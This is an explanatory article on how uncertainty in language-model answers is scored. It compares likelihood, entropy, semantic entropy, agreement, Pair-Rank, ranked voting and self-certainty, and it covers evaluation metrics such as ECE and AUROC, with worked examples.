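# Ranking-based measures of uncertainty in language models, compared with likelihood and entropy

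## How likelihood, entropy, agreement and rank each give an uncertainty score

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. People mostly use it to answer questions, and its answers are fluent whether or not they are right, so a reader cannot identify the wrong ones by how they sound. Uncertainty estimation gives each answer a number meant to help identify them. A user or a program can then accept the answers with good scores and withhold the others or pass them to a person.

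Likelihood measures estimate uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. Entropy measures use how widely probability spreads over the possible answers. Agreement measures need only text, because they compare the answers the model gives when asked the same question several times. Ranking-based measures use order, such as which answer the model puts first in a list. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into four families: confidence stated in words, internal probabilities, consistency between answers, and clustering of answers by meaning. Ranking is not a separate family in the survey and comes up mainly as one way to combine several stated confidences.

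*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) treats uncertainty as a property of the question, measured by how dispersed the model's possible answers are, and confidence as a property of one particular answer. Other papers let an uncertainty measure depend on the answer too. In either usage, an uncertainty measure should be high when the answer is likely to be wrong, and a confidence measure, usually a number from 0 to 1, should be high when it is likely to be right.

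### One question asked ten times

Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, and gets "Canberra" six times, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once.

The answers vary because of the way a model produces text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a token that marks the end. This drawing is what "sampling" means. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

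$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the sampling is. It raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If each city name is a single token, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so ten runs all give "Canberra". Lin and colleagues point out that every score built on repeated samples fails at this setting.

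A score from repeated samples therefore depends on the sampling temperature as well as the model, and studies use different temperatures. Xia and colleagues sample at temperature 1, while *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.4. The same model would appear more certain in the second study simply because the temperature is lower.

### Scores from token probabilities

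The simplest likelihood measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the answer:

$$\text{NLL}(x, y) = -\ln P(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \ln P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A probable answer has a low NLL. At temperature 1, the three cities have NLLs of 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30. The measure takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities, but the user needs access to them, and some commercial services don't show them.

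Length is the first difficulty. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note, the probability of a sequence shrinks exponentially with its length and its NLL grows roughly in proportion. The usual remedy is to average over the $N$ tokens of the answer. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

$$\text{Perplexity}(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

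Some authors, including Xia and colleagues, call the average itself perplexity. Both conventions rank answers the same way because the exponential preserves order.

Averaging over tokens can change which answer ranks as more certain. For example, a model might answer "Canberra" with probability 0.5 and write "The capital is Canberra" with token probabilities 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Ignoring the end marker, the one-word answer has an NLL of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.0, while the sentence has an NLL of 1.35 and a perplexity of 1.4. The single word is therefore more certain by NLL and the sentence more certain by perplexity, although both make the same claim. Kuhn and colleagues observe that dividing by length amounts to assuming that uncertainty does not depend on length. They find this assumption roughly sound in some settings and doubtful in others, such as when the reference answers are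 short and a long reply is a sign that something has gone wrong.

The second, more basic difficulty is that a likely sentence need not be true. A model learns from text which words tend to follow which, so, as Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition*, it captures what people are likely to write, which often overlaps heavily with the truth but is not the same. Sydney probably appears in writing about Australia more often than Canberra does, and a model that has not learned well which city is the capital may give Sydney a high probability for that reason alone. Generic replies also score well. Holtzman and colleagues note that "I don't know" often gets a high probability as a response to a question that has a good answer.

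NLL and perplexity score one answer. Predictive entropy scores the question, by taking the average NLL over everything the model might answer:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid x) \ln P(y \mid x)$$

Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same output, and it grows as probability spreads out. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. At temperature 0.5, the same model's entropy would be 0.59 nats. Each question has a single entropy score, so "Canberra" and "Sydney" share the same one when they are answers to the same question. The score can indicate that the question is hard, but not which answer to prefer.

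There are too many possible sentences to compute entropy exactly, so in practice people sample a few answers and average their NLLs. Kuhn and colleagues warn that this estimate is unreliable, because rare sentences have very large NLLs and one or two of them can dominate the average.

### Many wordings of one answer

Predictive entropy has another defect, which likelihood shares. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the wordings divide a fixed total of probability. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model is more likely to write "Bathtub". The probability given to "Bathtub" is taken from the listed option, although the two mean nearly the same thing. In another example, GPT-3, a model OpenAI released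 in 2020, correctly scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it scores "Canada" higher when the first option reads "U.S. of A."

Their remedy is to divide the probability of an option given the question by its probability after a bare stub such as "the answer is:", which corrects for the low probability of rare phrases. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. But on the easier part of ARC, another set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Competition between wordings evidently causes some errors, but correcting for it this way can introduce others.

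*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) sets a limit on the damage. Write $\mathcal{G}_\ell$ for all the wordings that mean the same as option $\ell$. The amount of competition is the probability that the listed wordings lose to their synonyms:

$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell} \left( P(\mathcal{G}_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \right)$$

If the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, competition cannot have changed the model's choice. For example, if the leading option has 0.50, the runner-up 0.20, and unlisted strings 0.25 in total, the runner-up would reach only 0.45 even if all the unlisted strings were its synonyms. But the leading option's true share could still be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75, so an uncertainty score based on 0.50 may be badly wrong even though the choice is safe.

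Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, deals with the problem by adding up probability over meanings before computing the entropy. The procedure has three steps. First, sample several answers. Next, sort them into groups that mean the same. Two answers go into one group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another makes the decision. Last, add up the probabilities in each group $c$ and take the entropy over groups:

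$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model asked for the capital of France. If it answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. Grouping the answers by meaning doesn't change this, because all three mean different things. If the answers are instead "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", with the same probabilities, ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but semantic entropy is 0.33, because the first two answers share a meaning and have a combined probability of 0.9.

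The score depends on how the answers are grouped. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the automatic judgement was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. That accuracy is good for short answers, but long answers are harder to put into a single group because they may agree on one point and differ on another.

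A later variant needs no access to token probabilities because it uses counts instead, so $P(c \mid x)$ is the share of sampled answers that fall in group $c$. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use their entropy measures to detect confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Arbitrariness matters because entropy can only detect errors that vary from one sample to the next.

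### Scores from comparing the answers

Sorting answers into groups forces a yes-or-no decision on every pair. Lin and colleagues avoid it by treating the sampled answers as points in a network, joined by links whose strength, from 0 to 1, is the similarity of the two answers. They then read three scores off this affinity graph:

- The degree score is the average dissimilarity between the sampled answers.
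- The eigenvalue score is a continuous count of how many distinct meanings the answers contain.
- The eccentricity score places the answers in a space where similar ones lie close together, and measures how far they spread around their centre.

The eigenvalue score is $\sum_k \max(0, 1 - \lambda_k)$, where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix computed from the similarities between answers. If every pair of answers is either identical or unrelated, the score equals the number of groups of identical answers. With intermediate similarities, it falls between whole numbers. Lin and colleagues give two examples with ten responses each. The score is slightly above 2 for a question about the rock group of Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters, and almost 6 for a question about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier.

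An answer's degree, which is its average similarity to the whole sample, can also serve as a confidence measure for that answer. In the Australian example, if two answers count as similar only when they name the same city, "Canberra" gets 0.6, "Sydney" 0.3 and "Melbourne" 0.1. These scores are still in regular use. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) computes degree, eigenvalue and semantic-entropy scores from 20 responses to each question, and combines them on the grounds that, once the responses have been sampled, all the scores might as well be used.

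When answers are short enough to match exactly, counting identical answers is enough to measure agreement. Lyu and colleagues define three such measures. The agreement rate is the share of samples that give the most frequent answer. The first–second distance is that share minus the share of the second most frequent answer. The third measure is based on the answer entropy, which is the entropy of the shares of the distinct answers.

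These measures can contradict one another. For example, the ten answers to the Australian question split 6/3/1, while the ten answers to a second question might split 6/1/1/1/1.

| Measure | Split 6/3/1 | Split 6/1/1/1/1 | Which looks more certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.6 | 0.6 | neither |
| First–second distance | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6/1/1/1/1 |
| Answer entropy, in nats | 0.90 | 1.23 | 6/3/1 |
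| Degree score (uncertainty) | 0.54 | 0.60 | 6/3/1 |
| Eigenvalue score (uncertainty) | 3 | 5 | 6/3/1 |

The agreement rate depends only on the votes for the most common answer, which gets six in both cases. The first–second distance also depends on the votes for the second most common answer, which gets three in one case and one in the other. Entropy and the graph scores depend on how all the votes are spread, and the votes are more spread out when there are four other answers than when there are two.

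The better verdict depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to know whether the majority answer would survive a larger sample should care about how close the rival answer is. If the ten answers are independent draws, the gap of 0.3 is about one standard error and the gap of 0.5 is more than two. With the smaller gap, another ten samples could quite easily put "Sydney" level. Someone who wants to know whether the model has any settled answer may reasonably worry more about five different replies than about three. Even a solid majority can be wrong in either case.

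Two papers that report an "entropy-based" score may order the same questions differently, so a reader has to check the formula. Lyu and colleagues compute a confidence between 0 and 1 by dividing the entropy by its largest possible value, the logarithm of the number of distinct answers, and subtracting the result from one. This gives the 6/3/1 split a confidence of 0.18 and the 6/1/1/1/1 split a higher confidence of 0.24, even though the second split has higher raw entropy. The order reverses because going from three distinct answers to five raises the maximum entropy by more than it raises the actual entropy. The same formula gives a confidence of zero both to a 5/5 split and to ten answers that are all different.

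### What order adds

All the scores so far treat each sample as a single answer. A model can also rank several answers, which gives information that the top answer leaves out. Suppose someone asks a model ten times for its three best guesses, in order. "Canberra" might come first in six lists and second in the other four, or first in six and missing from the other four. Counting first places gives 0.6 in both cases, though most people would trust the first result more.

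Orderings enter this subject in three ways that are easy to confuse:

- A model can rank several answers to one question. The score then comes from where an answer stands in the list, or from how steady the list is when someone repeats the request.
- A model can rank questions against each other, by picking the one it is more confident of having answered correctly. The score then comes from how often a question wins.
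- An evaluator can rank answers by any score at all, including a plain likelihood, and check whether the right answers end up near the top. Here the ranking tests a score that already exists, and the model under test never orders anything.

("Effective rank", which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, and some other hallucination detectors use, is a property of a matrix of the model's internal states and has nothing to do with ordering.)

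An order also leaves something out. The list "Canberra, Sydney" is the same whether the model's probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.99 and 0.01. Repeated comparisons can bring some of the lost distance back, and the standard tool for that is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $s_i$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ to its share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

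A model might compare questions about the capitals of Australia, Kazakhstan and Palau, picking the Australian question over the Kazakh one in three comparisons out of four, and the Kazakh one over the Palauan one in two out of three. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 6/(6+2) is 3/4 and 2/(2+1) is 2/3. They also predict that the model would pick the Australian question over the Palauan one six times out of seven, even though it never compared those two.

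Only the ratios between strengths matter, so doubling all three leaves the win probabilities unchanged. A strength is therefore not a probability of being right, and a developer who wants one has to rescale the strengths using questions with known answers. The formula also can't represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, fit Bradley–Terry strengths to models' choices between questions and report that such cycles occasionally occur. Fitting then gives the strengths that make the observed choices most probable, but these strengths don't show that the choices were inconsistent.

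To measure how far two orderings agree, the usual statistic is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of items and check whether both orderings place the two the same way round. With $C$ pairs in agreement and $D$ pairs in disagreement, among $n$ items without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for an exact reversal, and around 0 for unrelated orderings. If one run ranks four cities as Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and the next ranks them as Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney, Perth, five of the six pairs agree and one does not, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

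Tau does not depend on where in the list the two runs disagree. If the second run had been Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, Perth, tau would still be 0.67, even though the model's best guess would have changed, which it did not in the earlier example. Tau can therefore be high over a long list even when the first place is unstable, and the first place is what matters for a question with one right answer. Tau also measures only whether orderings match each other, so two runs can agree perfectly and both wrongly rank Sydney first.

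### How to tell whether a score is any good

An evaluator needs questions with known answers, the model's answers, and an uncertainty score for each of the model's answers. The evaluator can then check two separate things.

One is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Among answers with a confidence of 70%, about 70% should be correct. The standard error measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the $n$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch over bins $B_b$, weighted by size:

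$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{n} \left| \text{accuracy}(B_b) - \text{average confidence}(B_b) \right|$$

The other is discrimination, or whether right answers score better than wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no better than chance. Selective AUC measures something similar, but in terms of the accuracy a user would see. The evaluator withholds the least confident answers first, records the accuracy of the rest, and averages this accuracy over all shares of questions answered. Some papers, including that of Lin and colleagues, plot the same accuracy against the share of questions withheld and call the area under the curve AUARC.

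Confidence scores can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. For example, a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 30 of those are right. The table compares these scores with two alternatives for the same answers. The first halves every score, and the second gives every answer 0.75, the model's overall accuracy.

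| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Selective AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.45 and 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Halving the scores ruins the calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on which of two scores is larger. Any change that keeps the scores in the same order also leaves AUROC unchanged, such as squaring them, taking logarithms, or turning NLL into probability (with the sign reversed, so that high still means confident). ECE depends on the values themselves. In the last row, every answer gets the same score, which gives a perfect ECE but doesn't help the user decide which answers to doubt. Shrivastava and colleagues make the same point with a model that is right half the time and always states 0.5, and give this as their reason for judging scores mainly by selective AUC.

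Selective AUC also has a weakness, because it depends partly on how accurate the model is. In the last row, a useless score still gets 0.75 because the model is right three times in four. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, object to this kind of measure because a strong enough model makes every score look good. Selective AUC is safest for comparing two scores on the same set of answers.

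Huang and colleagues point out that NLL, semantic entropy and the eigenvalue score can take any value from zero upwards, while the degree score stays between 0 and 1. ECE can be used with an NLL of 3.2 only after someone converts it into a probability. Tests that use only the order of the scores apply to all of these measures without conversion, which is why AUROC is so common in this field and why Huang and colleagues proposed rank-calibration, which checks whether higher uncertainty goes with lower average answer quality. However, AUROC requires every answer to be marked right or wrong, which suits trivia better than summaries.

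The two kinds of test also favor different methods on real data. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, scored a small Llama model's answers to school mathematics problems by rescaled likelihood and by CoCoA, which multiplies NLL by the disagreement between samples. CoCoA had the better ECE, 0.081 against 0.104, and likelihood had the better AUROC, 0.838 against 0.786. A developer who wants to show users a percentage would choose CoCoA on those figures, and one who wants to send the most doubtful tenth of answers to a human checker would probably choose likelihood.

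## Pair-Rank and ranked voting, which use ordered lists of guesses

A developer who wants a percentage to show users could ask the model for one. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested this with five models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* Most of the stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether the answers were right or wrong. The average AUROC over eight datasets was 0.51 for GPT-3 and 0.63 for GPT-4. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 reasoned step by step and then stated 100% every time. It was right on 93.6% of the problems, so its ECE was a good 0.064, but its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

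Pair-Rank, one of the remedies Xiong and colleagues proposed, prompts the model for several guesses, keeps their order and discards the percentages. It assumes that a model may order two answers correctly even when it gives both inflated percentages.

### From lists to probabilities

The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model for its $K$ best guesses, likeliest first, and repeat the request $N$ times. Xiong and colleagues used five requests at a temperature of 0.7.
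2. Turn each list into pairs. For every two answers $u$ and $v$, record which came first. An answer in the list counts as ahead of an answer missing from it, and a list that contains neither gives no information about the pair.
3. Find the probability distribution $P$ over all the listed answers that best explains the recorded orderings.
4. Return the most probable answer, with its fitted probability as the confidence.

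The third step needs a formula for how likely an ordering is under a given $P$. Xiong and colleagues get one by supposing that the model writes its list by drawing answers at random from $P$ without replacement, so that no answer appears twice. Consider the moment when the first of $u$ and $v$ comes up. The earlier draws have removed other answers with a total probability of, say, $R$, so the chances of drawing $u$ and $v$ are now $P(u)/(1-R)$ and $P(v)/(1-R)$. Given that the draw is one of the two, the factor $1-R$ cancels, and the chance that it is $u$ does not depend on what came before:

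$$P(u \text{ before } v) = \frac{P(u)}{P(u)+P(v)}$$

This is the paper's Proposition 3.1, and it has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model. Shrivastava and colleagues apply that model to comparisons between questions, while Pair-Rank applies it to rival answers to one question. The best distribution is then the one that minimizes

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{u}\sum_{v}\mathbb{1}[u \text{ before } v \text{ in list } i]\,\ln\frac{P(u)}{P(u)+P(v)}, \qquad \sum_u P(u)=1$$

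The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the ordering occurs and 0 otherwise. To minimize the sum, a program gives each answer an unrestricted score, turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, and adjusts the scores in small steps by gradient descent.

Suppose we ask a model five times for an ordered list of three guesses at the capital of Australia. Three of the lists are "Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne" and two are "Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney". Canberra is ahead of Sydney in two lists and ahead of Melbourne in all five, and Sydney is ahead of Melbourne in three.

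| Answer | Share of first places | Pair-Rank | Fit to whole lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

A plain vote picks Sydney and Pair-Rank picks Canberra, because Canberra never falls below second place while Sydney comes last twice. Using the order gives the right answer here, but if the two names were swapped, Pair-Rank would wrongly pick Sydney. The fit also puts the chance of Canberra coming before Sydney at 0.51/(0.51 + 0.38), or 0.58, although this happened in only two of the five lists. This is because the two lists that put Melbourne above Sydney lower Sydney's score.

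### What the fit assumes

Pairs from the same list are not independent, but the objective adds them up as if they were. If Canberra is ahead of Sydney and Sydney is ahead of Melbourne, then Canberra must be ahead of Melbourne, yet the sum counts all three facts. A single response with ten guesses contributes 45 pairs. The last column of the table shows the results when the fit instead uses the probability of drawing each complete list. The order stays the same and the figures change by up to 0.06. With many lists, the two fits would converge if the other assumptions held, but an error margin based on the number of pairs would be much too narrow.

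A more serious difficulty is that the prompt asks for a sorted list, while the proposition describes random draws. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.51 and Sydney 0.49, and follows the instruction perfectly, it puts Canberra first every time. Canberra then has no losses to limit its score, so the best fit gives it a probability of 1. Pair-Rank therefore depends on the model making random sorting mistakes, and making them more often when two answers are close in probability.

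The fitted probabilities also sum to one over the answers the model listed, so if the right answer is not among them, the wrong answers still receive all of the probability.

### Tests of Pair-Rank

Xiong and colleagues tested Pair-Rank on GPT-4 with six datasets and compared it with two other ways of combining the same five responses: the agreement rate and confidence-weighted agreement. Confidence-weighted agreement adds up the stated confidences of the responses that gave a particular answer and divides by the total for all responses. The table gives the average over the datasets, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

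| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.120 (0.048–0.211) | 0.669 (0.563–0.844) |
| Confidence-weighted agreement | 0.115 (0.059–0.202) | 0.669 (0.410–0.844) |
| Pair-Rank | 0.069 (0.028–0.153) | 0.676 (0.619–0.803) |

(The paper prints an average ECE of 0.148 for confidence-weighted agreement, but its six figures average 0.115.)

Pair-Rank had the best average calibration by a clear margin, although it came first on only three of the six datasets. Confidence-weighted agreement had the best AUROC on five datasets but fell below chance on GSM8K, which left the three scores almost equal in average discrimination. Xiong and colleagues recommend Pair-Rank for uses that need the actual probability, such as calculating an expected loss, and confidence-weighted agreement for catching errors.

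Pair-Rank's calibration advantage is hard to explain from its objective alone. When a question has only two possible answers, the exact solution gives each answer the share of lists that put it first, which is the same as a plain vote. Yet two of Pair-Rank's best results came from yes-or-no datasets. Its ECE was 0.028 on questions about sport, against 0.134 for agreement, and 0.035 on StrategyQA, against 0.135. Some of the gain may come from details of the fitting, such as stopping gradient descent early, which would leave a unanimous answer somewhat below 1 and so help an overconfident model.

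The paper also compares black-box scores, which need only the model's text, with likelihood measures. Likelihood did better, with an overall AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522 for black-box scores, but neither was good. The comparison used GPT-3 and its stated confidence, so it doesn't show how Pair-Rank would compare with likelihood. When the prompt asked for several guesses, the average AUROC over five datasets was 0.54 for stated confidence, 0.60 for the length-normalized probability of the output, and 0.62 for the probability of only the tokens that give the answer. When GPT-3 reasoned step by step, the averages were 0.50, 0.56 and 0.55.

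The likelihood scores also had erratic ECEs. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, the raw probability of the output had an ECE of 0.523. The probability of such a long text is practically zero, so the ECE is almost exactly GPT-3's accuracy.

All of these models are several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Pair-Rank's calibration looks much worse in a newer test. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite short clips filmed from a person's point of view and asked it for the ten most likely next actions, five times per clip. The task was hard, and the top guess was right for only 15% of clips in one dataset and 3% in the other.

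Pair-Rank had the worst ECE for the top guess on both datasets, 0.70 and 0.64, compared with 0.60 on both for agreement and 0.24 and 0.25 for the confidence from a single response. It also concentrated its probability most heavily on a few actions. These results are consistent with the weaknesses in its assumptions. Its fitted probabilities summed to one even when the right action was missing from its ten best candidates, which happened for about half of the clips in the first dataset and 88% in the second. Although its probabilities were far too high, its order was useful, because its top ten included the right action more often than any other method's.

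### Electing an answer

Pair-Rank both chooses an answer and says how confident to be in it. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, use ordered lists only to choose. The usual way to choose among several samples is self-consistency, which takes the most frequent final answer. Researchers call this majority voting, even when the winner has less than half the votes. Wang and colleagues instead have the model end each response with a ranking of the possible answers, treat each ranking as a ballot, and count the ballots by one of three rules:

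- Instant-runoff voting looks for an answer that comes first on more than half of the ballots. If there is none, it removes the answer with the fewest first places, passes those ballots to their next choice, and repeats.
- The Borda count gives points for each place. With $m$ answers, first place earns $m$ points, second place $m-1$, and last place 1.
- Mean reciprocal rank gives 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and averages over the ballots.

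Suppose nine responses give four ballots reading "Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne", three reading "Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney" and two reading "Melbourne, Canberra, Sydney".

| Rule | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (first places) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Instant-runoff, second round | 5 | 4 | removed |
| Borda count | 21 | 17 | 16 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

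Sydney wins the majority vote, and Canberra wins under all three ranked rules. Five of the nine ballots rank Canberra above Sydney, but two of those five put Melbourne first, and the majority vote counts only first choices.

The ranked rules can also disagree with each other. Sydney comes first in three of the five lists from the Pair-Rank example, so instant-runoff elects it in the first round. Mean reciprocal rank also picks Sydney, by 0.73 to 0.70, but the Borda count picks Canberra, by 12 points to 11. Pair-Rank agrees with the Borda count here because, when every list orders the same complete set of answers, Pair-Rank's probabilities follow the order of total pairwise wins, which Borda points also count. In that case, Pair-Rank can be seen as a way of attaching probabilities to a Borda ranking.

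Wang and colleagues tested the rules on three multiple-choice datasets (common sense, school science and algebra) and three open-ended ones (facts from Wikidata, dates, and unscrambling words). They sampled eight responses per question from each of ten models. The table gives the average accuracy over the six datasets for five of the models.

| Model | Majority vote | Instant-runoff | Borda count | Mean reciprocal rank |
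|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.1% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 71.3% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| Phi-3-7B | 71.4% | 72.8% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.9% | 87.4% | 87.1% | 87.3% |

All three rules beat the majority vote on average for every model, but the strongest model gained half a point at most. Individual results vary more. GPT-3.5 improved by 13 points at unscrambling words under the Borda count, while GPT-4 lost about one point on algebra. Ranked ballots also produce fewer ties. On the common-sense questions, Llama-3-8B's answers tied on 5.1% of questions under majority voting and 2.3% under mean reciprocal rank.

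It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the ranking. The two methods used different prompts, since the worked examples for ranked voting weigh up every option and those for the majority vote end in a single answer. To test the effect of the prompt, Wang and colleagues took the top answer from one ranked response, without voting. This gave no consistent improvement and made results worse on the Wikidata questions. But on those same questions, their method beat the majority vote even with only one answer per ballot. A ballot with one answer has no ranking, so that part of the gain must come from the prompt or from chance.

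The paper measures accuracy throughout and reports neither ECE nor AUROC. A method can choose better answers without giving better confidence scores. In the nine-ballot example, Canberra's mean reciprocal rank is 0.67, but this is not a 67% chance of being right, since the three answers' scores add up to 1.83 rather than 1. An answer that always came second would score 0.5. The winning margin might still be a good confidence measure, but someone would have to test it on questions with known answers.

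### Ranking samples by token probability

In Pair-Rank and ranked voting, the model writes the order itself. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) instead ranks sampled responses by a score computed from token probabilities, and gives higher-ranked responses more votes.

Their score, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely. For a response of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is

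$$\text{Self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\big(V\cdot p(j\mid x,y_{<i})\big)$$

Self-certainty is zero when every token has probability $1/V$, and it rises as the distribution becomes more peaked. Likelihood depends only on the probability of the token the model produced, whereas self-certainty uses the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the model produces the first. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, self-certainty is 0.43. If they are 0.7, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 1.32, because the model has almost ruled out two tokens. The likelihood is 0.7 in both cases. Kang and colleagues found that likelihood and entropy scores tended to favor longer responses, and that self-certainty did not.

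To combine the score with voting, they rank the $N$ responses from most to least certain and give the response at rank $r$ a vote of

$$v(r) = (N-r+1)^p$$

With $p=0$, every response gets one vote, so the method is the same as majority voting. With a very large $p$, only the most certain response matters. Suppose the two most certain of five responses answer "Canberra" and the other three "Sydney". With $p=1$, Canberra wins by 5 + 4 = 9 votes to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. With $p=0.3$, Sydney wins by 3.6 to 3.1.

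Using ranks limits the effect of extreme scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Kang and colleagues also tried choosing the answer whose responses had the highest average self-certainty. With 64 responses per question, this method was 32.9% accurate, compared with 63.4% for majority voting and 64.1% for Borda voting. An average ignores how many responses support an answer, so an answer given by only one response can win if that response has a very high score.

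Most of the improvement still comes from the vote. Over four datasets of mathematics and code reasoning, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 47.9% from a single response. Taking the most self-certain response raised this to 52.7%, the majority vote to 56.2%, and Borda voting with $p=1.2$ to 56.5%. Borda voting thus added only about a third of a point to the majority vote, and Kang and colleagues chose $p$ by comparing results on the same datasets. Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as writing programs, where no vote is possible because every response is different. In that setting, choosing the most self-certain response beat using the model's single most probable output.

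Usman, Ayub and colleagues (2026), in *VisConf*, repeated the comparison with three models that answer questions about images. Borda voting with self-certainty averaged 55.7%, against 55.4% for the majority vote. Their own score, VisConf, multiplies a rescaled self-certainty by the share of the model's attention that goes to the image. Their voting rule gives the response ranked $r$ out of $N$ a weight of $(N-r)/(N-1)$, so the lowest-ranked response has no vote. The score and voting rule together reached 56.4%, an improvement of 0.98 points over the majority vote (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.18).

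These small gains come from very weak rankings. Usman and colleagues took questions that one of the models had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and measured how often a right response scored higher than a wrong one to the same question. The rate was 52.8% for self-certainty and 55.0% for VisConf, where chance is 50%. The usual AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a score that is high for every response to an easy question and low for every response to a hard one could have a good AUROC and still be useless for choosing between responses to the same question.

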